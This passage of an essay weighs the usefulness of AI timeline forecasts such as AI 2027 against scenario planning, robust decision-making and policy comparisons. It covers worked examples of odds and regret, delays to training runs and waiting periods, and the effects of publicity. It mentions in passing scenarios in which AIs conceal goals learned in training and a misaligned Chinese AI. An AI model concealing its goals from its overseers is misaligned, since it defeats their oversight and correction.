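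Planners can also play a game repeatedly. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, played its Taiwan game 24 times with varied assumptions for a January 2023 report, so it could tell which results kept recurring and which depended on one assumption. AI 2027 describes one path that splits into two endings, so its readers cannot tell these apart.

### Several stories at Shell

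Pierre Wack, a planner at Royal Dutch Shell, helped make scenario planning famous in the early 1970s. Shell's managers were used to a single forecast and to an oil price that barely changed. Wack's team gave them several accounts of the future, including some in which oil-producing countries restricted supply and the price rose sharply.

Wack explained the method in two 1985 articles for the *Harvard Business Review*. He cared less about predicting the price than about changing how managers saw their business. He also separated what was still uncertain from what was already bound to happen. In his example, heavy rain in the upper Ganges basin means that towns downstream will flood within days. Every scenario in a good set includes the flood, and the scenarios differ only in what is still uncertain.

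Planners in this tradition usually don't give probabilities. If they did, managers might pick the most likely story and plan only for that one, as they had done with the single forecast.

The two endings of AI 2027 split only after the AIs have become dangerous, and AI progress is equally fast in both up to that point. So a reader who wanted to prepare for slower progress would need another source.

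### Whether several stories improve judgement

Imagining more futures can also make people's probabilities inconsistent. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes asking experts to work through scenarios for the future of Japan and of Canada, including Quebec's secession. Afterwards, some gave mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 100%.

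Suppose a homeowner thinks there is a 30% chance that the boiler will fail this winter and a 70% chance that it won't. A friend asks about a frozen pipe, a broken pump, a leak and an electrical fault, one at a time. Each sounds possible, so the homeowner gives each a 15% chance of being what breaks the boiler. Those estimates put the chance of failure at 60%, but the homeowner still puts the chance of survival at 70%, for a total of 130%. If the homeowner scales the numbers down to add up to 100%, the estimated chance of failure rises from 30% to 46% without any new evidence about the boiler.

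Tetlock divided his experts into "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many. Foxes were usually the better forecasters. Collins reports in *Expert Political judgment*, his notes on Tetlock's book, that foxes surprised by events changed their minds by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. But foxes were also more likely to give probabilities that added up to more than one, because they found more of the stories believable.

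Training may reduce the problem. In a later forecasting project that Tetlock helped to lead, some forecasters were trained in probability and others in developing scenarios, for less than an hour a year. The scenario course covered assumptions, causes, and best and worst cases, but it also taught that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100%. In *Better forecasting*, Collins calls the training a rare success in teaching people to overcome their biases. This is some support for using scenarios along with a check on the arithmetic, but it doesn't show that imagining several futures would help without that check.

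### Schneider's demand for probabilities

Climate scientists have argued about whether scenarios should come with probabilities. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions in the 21st century. Its experts used six computer models and declined to say how likely any scenario was. The IPCC explained that scenarios help people think about complex systems that are inherently unpredictable or whose science is very uncertain. It then used the scenarios in its 2001 assessment, which projected that the world would warm 1.4 to 5.8 °C by 2100.

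The climate scientist Stephen Schneider argued in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that people had to know how likely extreme warming was before they could deal with it. A city planning a sea wall, for example, would spend much more if the chance of extreme warming were 20% rather than 1%. The IPCC (2007) later summarised the argument for giving probabilities, which is that if experts refuse to do so, decision-makers will supply their own without the techniques experts use to control known biases.

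Grubler and Nakicenovic, two of the scientists who had worked on the scenarios, disagreed. In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001), they replied that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely.

Lempert, Nakicenovic and two colleagues later developed the argument further in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (2004). They describe climate policy as a case of deep uncertainty, in which people do not know or cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities or the values at stake. They accept probabilities for some physical quantities, which researchers can estimate by comparing models with temperature records going back to 1856. They are more doubtful about probabilities for emissions, which depend on technology and society, because the 21st century may differ from the 20th as much as the 20th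 did from the 19th.

Lempert and colleagues also worry about how officials would use the numbers. Officials tend to believe the probabilities that suit their own values and priorities, and they may treat any distribution as a true measure of how likely events are. Lempert and colleagues call this second mistake the "fallacy of misplaced concreteness", a term from the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead. It is close to the mistake titotal fears readers will make with the timelines model.

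Which scenarios are worth considering depends on who will use them. *Global-Change Scenarios*, a report from the US Climate Change Science Program, contrasts people who must adapt to climate change with governments deciding whether to limit it. A port manager has almost no influence on global emissions, so the manager can treat other people's decisions as one more uncertainty and reasonably ignore a future that governments will probably prevent. Governments cannot ignore it on those grounds. If they left out high emissions because they expected strict climate policy, and then concluded that strict policy was unnecessary, their reasoning would be circular.

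Lifland's law student is in the port manager's position. One student's career choice will not affect when AGI arrives, so the student needs some idea of the odds. A government deciding whether to regulate AI needs to know what would happen if it did nothing, and a forecast that assumes a sensible response could make regulation look unnecessary. Forecasters can avoid this circularity by giving odds that assume no new policy, but that does not answer the objection about deep uncertainty, because they still need a basis for those odds.

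### AI scenarios without odds

Public bodies that write about the future of AI have mostly taken Grübler and Nakicenovic's side. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), presents four scenarios in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Hobbs and colleagues give evidence for and against each but assign no probabilities, because they consider the uncertainty too great.

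The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five scenarios, from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off", and treats their likelihood as out of scope. The office developed its method for an earlier set of scenarios. It chose five important uncertainties, such as how capable AI becomes and whether countries cooperate, and gave each two extreme outcomes. Of the 32 possible combinations, it kept the 13 that were coherent, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The new set uses six uncertainties.

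The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, also wanted variety. *The future of AI* has five scenarios with two endings each, which CFG chose both for their plausibility and to provoke thought.

Scenarios published without probabilities still leave readers to judge how likely each one is. The experts Hobbs and colleagues consulted thought a wide range of futures was plausible, but the performance they expected in 2030 matched the middle two of the four scenarios. A reader who saw only the list might give each scenario a 25% chance, the kind of amateur guess that Schneider's side warned about.

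The choice of scenarios also reflects a view of what is likely. The OECD paper, which used information up to October 2025, includes a scenario in which AI stays at roughly its level at that time. The UK set, published in June 2026, does not, so the Government Office for Science in effect judged a complete halt too unlikely to include. By then, the office could report that METR's time horizon at a 50% success rate had reached 12 hours. Even in the office's slowest scenario, AIs write nearly all code by 2030.

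"Take-Off" resembles AI 2027 in several ways. From 2029, the leading AIs outperform experts at almost every mental task, the United States and China race each other, and the AIs conceal goals that they picked up in training. A government department can use this story to check whether its plans would work in such a future, without agreeing that it is likely. The office leaves out any response by the UK government so that departments can test their own. But a department dividing a budget between preparing for "Take-Off" and preparing for "Slow Burn" has to judge which is more likely, and the scenarios are not ranked by likelihood.

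### A story that its author does not believe

titotal wrote a scenario too. In *Slopworld 2035*, AI destroys civilisation without ever becoming cleverer than people. A company called Vastum replaces architects with a chatbot that designs cheap, badly planned buildings. Other industries copy it, and companies that profit from AI discredit the experts who complain. Eventually an AI warning system mistakes escaped balloons for missiles and starts a nuclear war.

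Like AI 2027, the story cites many sources, which describe real trends such as scientists pasting chatbot text into papers. Unlike AI 2027, it has a disclaimer near the top: "This is not a forecast. This story probably won't happen." After the story, titotal explains why he doubts it. For it to happen, AI would have to improve, the public would have to accept much more of it, and a few very rich people would need enough power to override any backlash.

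titotal also warns generally about mixing science fiction with forecasts. Readers of fiction suspend their disbelief, which is the opposite of what they need to do when judging a forecast. Stories are bad at expressing uncertainty, because the writer has to say that one thing happened. They can also hide a lack of expertise, and titotal admits he only read up a little on architecture.

His label is hard to miss, and he gives up little by using it, since he wants to illustrate a worry and isn't predicting a date. Kokotajlo and colleagues could not honestly have used the same label, because they meant their scenario as a forecast. But they could have put an equally plain sentence in the same place, saying how likely they thought the main events were and which details they had made up to complete the story.

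Even titotal makes some claims about probability. He says that his scenario is unlikely, but that he is much more sceptical of the usual stories of AI doom, partly because his needs less capable AI. Readers can tell from this that he thinks his scenario is more likely than the usual ones, but not whether he gives it one chance in ten or one in ten thousand.

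## Whether a weak model is better than none for making decisions

titotal could leave the odds out of his story because nobody had to act on it. Someone planning a career has to choose with or without good odds, and Lifland's defence of flawed models starts there. He argues that many decisions depend on when AGI arrives and that nobody can put them all off until forecasts improve. People who refuse to give a date still act, in his view, as if they had one in mind. Given that, he prefers a flawed model plus intuition to intuition alone.

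### A law student's odds

In Lifland's example, a student thinks there is about a 10% chance that AGI will arrive before they graduate from law school. They would regret going if it did and be glad they went if it didn't, and they decide that 10% is low enough to enrol.

Putting money on the outcomes shows how much the percentage matters. Suppose law school costs $240,000 in fees and lost pay, and the student loses all of it if AGI arrives early, before the degree has paid off. If AGI arrives late, the student ends up ahead by some amount. With p as the chance of early arrival, going is the better bet when

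(1 − p) × gain > p × $240,000

So the student should go if p is below gain / (gain + $240,000). This break-even point varies a lot with how much a student stands to gain:

| Gain if AGI arrives late | Go if the chance of early AGI is below | Choice at 10% | Choice at 30% | Choice at 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $960,000 | 80% | Go | Go | Go |
| $240,000 | 50% | Go | Go | Don't go |
| $60,000 | 20% | Go | Don't go | Don't go |

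Suppose corrections to a model cut the student's odds of early AGI from 55% to 30%, as they did for Lifland's odds of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. Only the student in the middle row would choose differently. If the true chance is 30%, law school is worth $96,000 on average to that student, who would turn it down if they believed the chance was 55%.

The student in the top row can ignore the dispute over the model, because all the disputed numbers are below the student's break-even point of 80%. A better model is worth having when the plausible answers lie on both sides of the break-even point.

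The table also limits what Lifland can infer when someone refuses to give a number. He says that people who ignore AGI as too speculative are in effect assuming it is far away, and that people who avoid costly commitments are in effect assuming it could be near. That is fair, but a student in the top row who enrols without a forecast has only assumed that the chance is below 80%. People can have good reasons for such a loose assumption without running a simulation.

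### Mixing a model with intuition

Lifland relies mainly on explicit models, which he then adjusts by intuition. He is happy with a purely intuitive number when a decision doesn't justify the work of building a model. He thinks considering timelines without any numbers is worse, but still much better than not considering timelines at all. He also thinks his recent models are far better than his earlier estimates, which were closer to guesses. This is one forecaster's opinion of his own work, and nobody can check it yet against the date AGI arrives.

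Even a poor second estimate can improve a forecast. Suppose a forecaster's intuition about a date is typically wrong by 4 years and a model is typically wrong by 8. If the two errors are unrelated, the best weighted average gives the model 20% of the weight, which reduces the typical error to about 3.6 years. Giving the model half the weight raises the typical error to about 4.5 years, which is worse than intuition alone.

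The model also helps less if it shares the forecaster's mistakes. In this example, a correlation of 0.5 between their errors (0 means unrelated, 1 means they move in step) is enough to make the model useless, so the best weight for it is zero.

The timelines model's output probably overlaps with Lifland's intuition, because many of its inputs were his own guesses. Averaging the two would partly count the same hunch twice. But METR's measurements came from outside the group, and the modelling led Kokotajlo to move his median later and Lifland to move his earlier. Because their forecasts moved closer together, both probably learned something from the exercise, though both could still be wrong.

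Readers have a harder job than the forecasters, because they have to decide how much weight to give a number they have already seen. In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of numbers in front of people and then asked them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Psychologists call this effect anchoring. Unlike the wheel, a forecast of 2027 contains some evidence about AI, which makes it more sensible to use but may also make it harder to discard after someone finds a bug. A reader whose estimate moves from 2035 to 2029 because of a model may move it back only to 2031 after hearing that the model was wrong.

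### Samuelson's projections and a faulty spreadsheet

JWS, a commenter on titotal's critique, argued that a shoddy toy model can be worse than none, and gave two examples from economics.

Paul Samuelson projected that the Soviet economy would overtake that of the United States. The 1961 edition of his textbook *Economics* said this could happen as early as 1984 or as late as 1997. By the 1980 edition, the dates were 2002 and 2012, and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. The arithmetic was sound, since an economy half the size of another catches up in about 23 years if it grows three percentage points faster each year, and in about 35 years if it grows two points faster. The projection failed because Soviet growth slowed and the official figures were unreliable. Samuelson postponed the dates and kept the method, when the delay should have raised doubts about it.

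The other was *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), in which Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that economies shrank by an average of 0.1% a year when public debt exceeded 90% of national income. JWS remembers people using the paper to win arguments for austerity in Europe. In 2013 Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin recalculated the average and found growth of 2.2%. A spreadsheet error had left out five of the 20 countries, as JWS says, but missing years of data and an unusual way of weighting countries accounted for more of the difference. The corrected figures still showed slower growth at high debt, but not the sudden drop that had made the paper so quotable.

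The debt paper shows how a number can crowd out better evidence. Someone who argues from the different histories of Japan, Greece and Britain will struggle against an opponent who can quote a single threshold. But JWS does not show that governments would have chosen better without the paper, and many politicians wanted to cut spending anyway. The Soviet example similarly lacks a comparison between Samuelson's projections and what his readers would otherwise have believed.

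Even so, the examples refute the idea that any model beats none. Ben West, whom JWS was answering, explained that by "model" he had meant any reason for a belief, including a hunch. Nobody can decide anything without a model in that sense, so his claim no longer favours a simulation over careful thought. JWS's alternatives included doing the calculation, discarding it, and going with your gut. A forecaster who did this would learn from building the model and have less reason to cling to its answer.

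### The least bad model

West also asked which less shoddy model titotal thought people should use instead. Thane Ruthenis rejected "least bad" as a defence, arguing that forecasts should not be judged relative to one another.

A model can be the best available and still not be reliable enough for some decisions. Suppose a hiker has three maps of a mountain, all drawn from memory by people who went there once, and one is better than the other two. The hiker should prefer that map when choosing a path in daylight, but should not follow it along a cliff edge in fog.

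Lifland agreed that a model's absolute usefulness matters, but said its relative usefulness should count for quite a lot in deciding whether to publish. This is reasonable because other forecasters can build on the best existing attempt even if it is poor. But relative usefulness doesn't settle whether a student should rely on the model. It was also unclear whether this model was the best available. Peter Wildeford, another forecaster, had used METR's data to produce a median of 2030 with less than a 10% chance of 2027, and he thought far fewer of titotal's criticisms applied to his version.

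A commenter called Arepo suggested that the standard of evidence should depend on what readers are asked to do. Weak evidence is enough if AI 2027 asks people not to dismiss the possibility of AGI in 2027, but it needs much better evidence to ask them to move a large share of the world's charitable money into preparing for that year. The law students' break-even points follow the same principle. A small precaution is worthwhile even at low odds, but a drastic one requires confidence that the odds are high.

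### Plans that hold up when the forecast is wrong

titotal's alternative is to make plans "robust to extreme uncertainty" and to avoid actions that could go badly wrong if a person turns out to be mistaken about AI.

Gregory Lewis, defending him, said that for someone who still wants to use models, this might mean collecting a wide range of them, including some in which progress slows or stops, and giving the AI 2027 model very little weight. Suppose the other models average a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. If the AI 2027 model has a tenth of the weight, correcting its estimate from 55% to 30% lowers the combined estimate from 14.5% to 12%. If it has half the weight, the same correction lowers the combined estimate from 32.5% to 20%.

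To get a wide range of forecasts, we need models that work differently, since ten versions of one curve would share its mistakes. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), for example, ties METR's time-horizon trend to the growth of computing power. If computing power grows half as fast, so does the time horizon, and its doubling time rises from seven months to fourteen. The model leaves out the possibility that AIs set off runaway progress by improving software alone, which is close to what happens in AI 2027. Somebody still has to decide how much weight to give each model, and there is no record of past AGI forecasts to base this on.

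Robert Lempert and other researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, developed robust decision making, a method that postpones judging how likely each future is. Analysts using it start with a plan and use simple models to test it in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, whereas most analysts start with a forecast and look for the plan that does best if the forecast is right. They look for what the futures in which the plan fails have in common, change the plan to guard against them, and test it again. They then work out how likely the remaining failures would have to be for a different plan to be better. A toy model can be good enough for this because the analysts use it to find weaknesses in the plan, without having to treat its output as a prediction.

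Suppose the student in the middle row can also take an evening course, which is cheaper but leads to a less lucrative career. Regret, in the table below, is how far a choice falls short of the best one for the future that actually happens:

| Choice | If AGI arrives late | If AGI arrives early | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time law school | Gains $240,000 | Loses $240,000 | $240,000 |
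| Evening course | Gains $150,000 | Loses $60,000 | $90,000 |
| No law school | $0 | $0 | $240,000 |

The evening course is close to the best choice in both futures, though it is the best in neither. On average it beats the alternatives if the chance of early AGI is between 33% and about 71%. A student who has no idea of the odds could reasonably take it.

But if the chance of early AGI is only 5%, the evening course, which is the safe choice, is worth about $76,500 less on average than going full time. Lifland's main answer to titotal is that people cannot make robust plans without at least a vague idea of how likely the various possibilities are. "Extreme uncertainty" could mean that AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next 1,000 years, which gives it a 1% chance in the next ten, and a student should then enrol full time. It could also mean giving some weight to the people who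 run AI companies, many of whom expect AGI soon, in which case the student might hesitate.

Lifland is right that robust planning needs some idea of the odds, since someone has to decide which futures are worth guarding against. But that takes much less information than predicting a date. The student only has to know whether the chance is clearly below 33%, clearly above 71%, or somewhere in between.

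A few plans may need even less. *Enough about AI timelines* argues that people should choose work that makes sense on any timeline, and that anyone who changes strategy with every new AI model is following the trend too closely. Its example is PauseAI, a campaign to halt the development of more powerful AI, whose demand does not depend on how advanced AI has become. One respondent agrees that people focus too much on a median year, but thinks they should plan around the full range of possible dates. Even PauseAI's supporters need some view of the odds if a pause delays useful technology, because the delay is easier to justify when the danger is close.

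### Ranges of probability

Anthony DiGiovanni asked Lifland why he used precise probabilities for estimates that rested on intuition. DiGiovanni argues that if the evidence is too ambiguous to favour 20% over 30%, choosing either is arbitrary. He would instead keep a range of probabilities and prefer one option to another only if it does at least as well at every probability in the range, and better at some.

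Suppose the student's probability of early AGI ranges from 20% to 45%. Across that range, both full-time study and the evening course are better than staying out of law school, so the student should take one of them. But full-time study is the better choice below 33%, and the evening course above it. On DiGiovanni's view, the consequences then give the student no reason to prefer one over the other, and the student may choose either.

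Ryan Greenblatt replied that an ideal reasoner would have precise probabilities and choose the option with the best average result. He thinks people also usually do better by acting on their best estimate, provided they allow for errors in their models and avoid actions with a large downside. He suspects that a range covering every reasonable belief would run from almost 0% to almost 100%, and so rule out hardly anything.

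DiGiovanni answered that ranges need not be that wide for everyday goals, and that his rule does not favour doing nothing. Under it, if neither of two options is better across the whole range, both are acceptable, even if one is to carry on as before. He also rejects judging beliefs by how well they perform, because he thinks they should reflect the evidence even when a made-up number would be more convenient.

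For the student, the two approaches lead to similar results near the break-even point. A best guess of 30% favours full-time study and a best guess of 35% favours the evening course, but the two options differ by less than $10,000 on average in either case, so treating both as acceptable costs little. At the ends of the range the difference is more than $30,000, so a student who could rule out part of the range would benefit. A weak model might help with that, for example by giving the student reason to think 45% is too high, even if it gave no good reason to choose 24% over 28%. But DiGiovanni's approach has a similar weakness, because somebody has to decide where the range ends, and an endpoint of 45% is not obviously less arbitrary than a best guess of 28%.

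### Waiting is also a bet

The essay *The practical value of flawed models* accepts most of titotal's technical criticism but rejects his conclusion. It argues that ignoring a weak model does not avoid the risk, because people will act on some other model, such as the assumption that staying in their current job is usually right. It adds that failing to prepare for early AGI could do more harm than preparing unnecessarily. People who prepare and are wrong may be embarrassed, lose credibility or damage their careers. If AGI does arrive early, people who did not prepare may have missed the chance to protect themselves from mass unemployment or to help prevent a disaster.

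Suppose that being caught unprepared for early AGI would be 20 times as bad as having to prepare. Preparing is then worthwhile if the chance of early AGI is above 5%. This is a good reason to act on weak evidence, but it also makes the timelines model less important, because preparing is worthwhile whether the chance is 30% or 55%. Someone who trusted Wildeford's forecast or several of titotal's curves might well prepare too.

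The result depends on people giving up little to prepare. The essay calls a few years of lower savings or delayed family planning a fair hedge, and says a talented computer science student who drops out to work on AI safety will be fine. But $5,000 invested at 5% a year grows to about $27,600 in 35 years, so skipping three such deposits costs roughly $80,000 by retirement. Some people who delay having children will find that they can't have them later. These choices may still be right for someone who considers early AGI likely, but the potential losses are large enough for the odds to matter.

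The essay grants that for people who work on AI policy, a false alarm may instead be the worse mistake, because officials may not listen the next time. Its stronger point is that a good hedge may not exist. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might work on state laws or with the current administration, while someone who expects it in 30 years might spend a decade building expertise in industry or a federal agency. A person who tries to do some of each could do poorly in either case.

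Suppose each of the two specialised careers is worth 10 if its timeline is right and 0 if it is wrong, while a compromise is worth 3 either way. The compromise is never the best choice, because at least one of the specialised careers is worth 5 or more on average whatever the odds. The person only has to judge whether early AGI is more likely than not, and even rough evidence could settle that. This is the strongest case for using a weak model, provided that its errors aren't all in the same direction.

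It applies more to one person than to a whole field. A hundred people can prepare for both futures if sixty choose one career and forty choose the other. Governments also have options that are useful on many timelines. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes asking AI companies to share more about their systems' capabilities, so that outside experts can study the trends. CFG recommends testing policies against a range of futures to find policies that work across that range. The Government Office for Science expects the real future to mix elements of its scenarios, so a policy that works only if one scenario comes true in full would do badly.

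### Dating an event and comparing options

A model that is too weak to predict when an event will happen may still help someone choose between two ways of influencing it. Suppose a model predicts that AGI will arrive in 2029, but it actually arrives in 2032. If someone runs the model with and without a new policy, the same error affects both runs, and much of it may cancel out when they compare the results.

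The AI Futures Project has moved some of its work in this direction. Its second large scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the story, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence by ten years, from 2030 to 2040.

The group also uses its models to judge what AI companies do. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A day later, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thought the true delay was probably slightly longer.

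Six weeks can shrink to a few days because other research continues in the meantime. Lifland compared the delay with a waiting period, in which a company may not use a new model for AI research until some time after training it. Anthropic promised to try a wait of 14 days, and its chief executive proposed 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model for themselves. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimated the effect of a stricter measure, a cap of 15% on the share of computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable:

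| Measure | Estimate by | Event it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
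| 60-day wait for every new model | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 15% cap on computing power from January 2027 | Larsen and Dean | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the events differ. The estimates also come from closely related models, so Gould and Bostock's agreement with Lifland is not independent evidence. But someone choosing between these measures mostly needs to know whether each would gain days, months or a year.

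By a rough calculation, the training-delay estimate could be three or four times too low without changing the ranking. The postponement is about 42 days times the delayed run's share of all AI progress during that period, so an estimate of 2 to 3 days implies a share of 5% to 7%. If the true share were 20%, the postponement would be about 8 days, still less than the two weeks from a repeated 14-day wait. The share would have to reach a third to match that.

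Some errors do not cancel when policies are compared, because they concern the thing a policy changes. If progress depends mainly on computing power and very little on AIs doing research, a waiting period achieves less than Lifland estimates, and caps on computing power look better by comparison. When two options are close, errors like this can reverse their order. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (posting as elifland and romeo, 2026) rate caps as similar to waiting periods or slightly better, but say they may well change their minds. Larsen and Dean are likewise not very confident in any particular detail of their proposal.

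Modellers can check whether a model's ranking of policies holds up by changing the assumption that people disagree about most. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) does this with a model of how an AI company should find extra computing power for safety research. One policy takes it from customers, mostly early on. In the model, this policy lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is assumed to be lower. In both cases, the result is within one percentage point of that of the best policy tested that also takes computing power from capabilities research. Two regulators who put the danger at 75% and 25% could therefore agree on the policy, as long as they both accept the model's equations for how safety research reduces the danger.

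A comparison also covers only the outcomes that the forecasting model measures. Anthropic delayed its training run mainly to improve the AI's alignment and make its weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) harder to steal. The company's chief executive describes six weeks as a substantial delay when rivals are rarely more than a few months behind (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Lifland's estimate of 2 to 3 days is for how much the delay slows AI down. Anyone judging whether the delay was worthwhile also needs to know how much safer the AI and its weights will be in January.

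## What wide publicity gains and costs

Forecasters can publish a model without promoting it. They can post the code where specialists will find it, answer questions for a few months, and approach newspapers later, if at all. The AI Futures Project now does some of this. Lifland told AXRP that the group has a newsletter for niche or unpolished research notes, separate from the one that announces its large projects. In April 2025, however, it released the timelines model with a story it hoped would reach a wide audience.

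Publishing a model for specialists is enough for other forecasters to reuse its code or find faults in it. Promoting it more widely reaches people who will never open the code, including some who run governments or manage other people's money. Most of the disagreement about publicity is over what these people do after reading the scenario.

### The audience for AI 2027

A few weeks after the launch, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported almost a million visitors to the website and 166,000 views of their interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Team members had spoken at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists. By June, when titotal posted his critique, a YouTube video about the scenario had millions of views. Lifland told AXRP that this was roughly the 90th percentile of what he had expected. Probably far fewer people finished the story than visited the website, because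 the story is long.

One reader was the US vice-president, JD Vance. In May 2025 he told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat on Douthat's podcast, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," meaning Kokotajlo, whom Douthat had interviewed earlier. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because if China didn't pause too, Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI.

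Zvi Mowshowitz was delighted, and his newsletter that week, *AI #117*, praised Vance for thinking seriously about AI and told readers to write that essay because someone might read it. A year later, Rodriguez and Cox still mentioned Vance when introducing the group's next scenario. But the interview shows only that a very senior official had read AI 2027 and was willing to discuss a pause, and nobody has shown that AI 2027 changed a decision.

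Lifland also thinks that people who entered AI safety through AI 2027 probably have a clearer idea of what could go wrong than they would have had otherwise. That is plausible, but it is an author's impression of his own readers.

### Publicity as a form of review

titotal's critique gave both sides of an older argument something to use. The economist Tyler Cowen called it excellent and said it vindicated his view that "AI doom talk needs traditional peer review and formal modeling". Zvi thought this was absurd. "This is the peer! This is the review!" he wrote, adding that traditional peer review is completely broken in this field. titotal had looked at the model only because the story kept spreading, so Zvi's advice to anyone who wants reviewers is to earn them with views.

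The story attracted criticism within weeks. Peter Johnson complained on Reddit that the timelines model would predict AGI within a few years even if it started from "a sloth with an abacus". The 15-nanosecond test exposed the same fault. Kokotajlo and colleagues admitted that they had implemented the superexponential trend in a quick-and-dirty way. They later paid Johnson $500, the same amount they paid titotal.

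Other critics challenged the takeoff forecast, in which AI research eventually runs about 250 times as fast as it would without AI. Steve Newman invoked Amdahl's law, under which the part of a job that can't be sped up limits the speed of the whole. If 5% of AI research stayed at its old pace, the whole could go at most 20 times as fast. For a 250-fold speed-up, that share could be at most 0.4%. Ryan Greenblatt replied that by then the AIs would be better than the best human researchers at every task, so no human step would hold them up. He thought a shortage of computing power for experiments was the more serious limit. Their exchange identified a specific question for later work: how far better research ideas can make up for limited computing power.

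Still, publicity was an inefficient way to find errors in the timelines model. It drew in millions of people, two of whom earned $500 each for criticising the model. For $5,000, the group could have offered ten modellers the same amount to look for errors in the code before launch, instead of relying on reviewers who apparently skipped the timelines write-up.

Reviewing a forecast before publicising it matters because corrections reach fewer people than the original. If a million people read a forecast and one in twenty later hears about a correction, 950,000 still have the wrong number. If reviewers find the mistake first, those readers never see it. titotal posted his critique 11 weeks after the launch, when the first readers were no longer paying attention.

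A journal editor would also have chosen reviewers who were independent of the authors, and could have refused to publish until the authors fixed the problems. But journals often take many months to publish. METR had published its time-horizon data only weeks before AI 2027 came out, so a forecast built on those data might have been out of date by the time it appeared. Journal reviewers also don't always run the code. Cowen is right that review should come before promotion, but a journal doesn't have to do the review.

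Attention also does not necessarily go where it is most useful. Lifland was surprised that so much of the good criticism concerned the timelines model, because he considered the story and the takeoff model more important. Critics had a reason to focus on timelines, since the early date was the most striking thing about AI 2027. Lifland also told AXRP that he was disappointed by how little high-quality work had built on the scenario, especially given its audience. The rival scenarios people submitted were less exciting than the group had hoped.

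Critics must compete for attention too. Zvi liked the substance of titotal's post but objected to the word "bad" in its title, which he thought served mainly to lower the status of AI 2027. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, defended the title, pointing out that many people read nothing else and that titotal wanted to tell them a prestigious model did not deserve its prestige. Nanda has a point, because a gentler title would probably have reached fewer of the people AI 2027 had misled. But this also means that a heavily promoted forecast tends to get a rebuttal that is promoted the same way, and most people will remember a verdict on the model without knowing the reasons for it.

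### Scenarios and arms races

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. In his best-known example, a sound bank fails because people hear a false rumour that it is failing and rush to withdraw their money. Some critics fear that AI 2027 could work the same way, with American and Chinese leaders racing because a famous story led each side to expect the other to race.

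In a footnote to AI 2027, the authors wrote that they were emphatically not trying to bring about what they described. But readers may draw their own lesson from the plot, much of which is a techno-thriller about competition with China. In Lifland's summary for AXRP, the Chinese AI is misaligned in both endings, while the American one is safe in the hopeful ending. A reader could easily conclude that the way to get a safe AI is for America to win.

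A simple game shows why the lesson matters. Suppose a government values the possible outcomes like this:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We slow down | 10 | 0 |
| We race | 6 | 4 |

If q is the chance that the rival slows down, slowing down is worth 10q on average and racing is worth 6q + 4(1 − q). Slowing down is therefore better when q is above 50%. A story that lowers a leader's estimate of q from 60% to 40% would make the government switch from slowing down to racing. If the story had this effect on both governments, both would race, as each had thought likely of the other.

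But AI 2027 also warns that racing could kill everyone. A leader who believes this will no longer value a race at 4. If a race is as bad as losing, that 4 becomes 0, and slowing down is better whenever there is any chance the rival will do the same. So the story can push a reader toward racing or toward slowing down, depending on whether the rivalry or the danger made the stronger impression.

Vance's answer contains some of both. People who see it as a failure point out that he immediately brought up China. Others reply that American officials had treated new technology as a contest with China for about a decade, so it was an achievement that he didn't dismiss a pause outright. The second reading seems fairer to the authors, since they didn't invent the rivalry. But nobody can tell which way the story moved Vance without knowing what he would have said before reading it. People in China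 also discussed the story in news outlets, forums and videos.

Forecasts have helped drive an arms race before. In the late 1950s, American officials and politicians predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" and expanded the US missile programmes soon after taking office in 1961. That September, intelligence analysts cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The United States also had other reasons to build missiles, but the forecast influenced policy before analysts corrected it, and the country kept the missiles afterwards.

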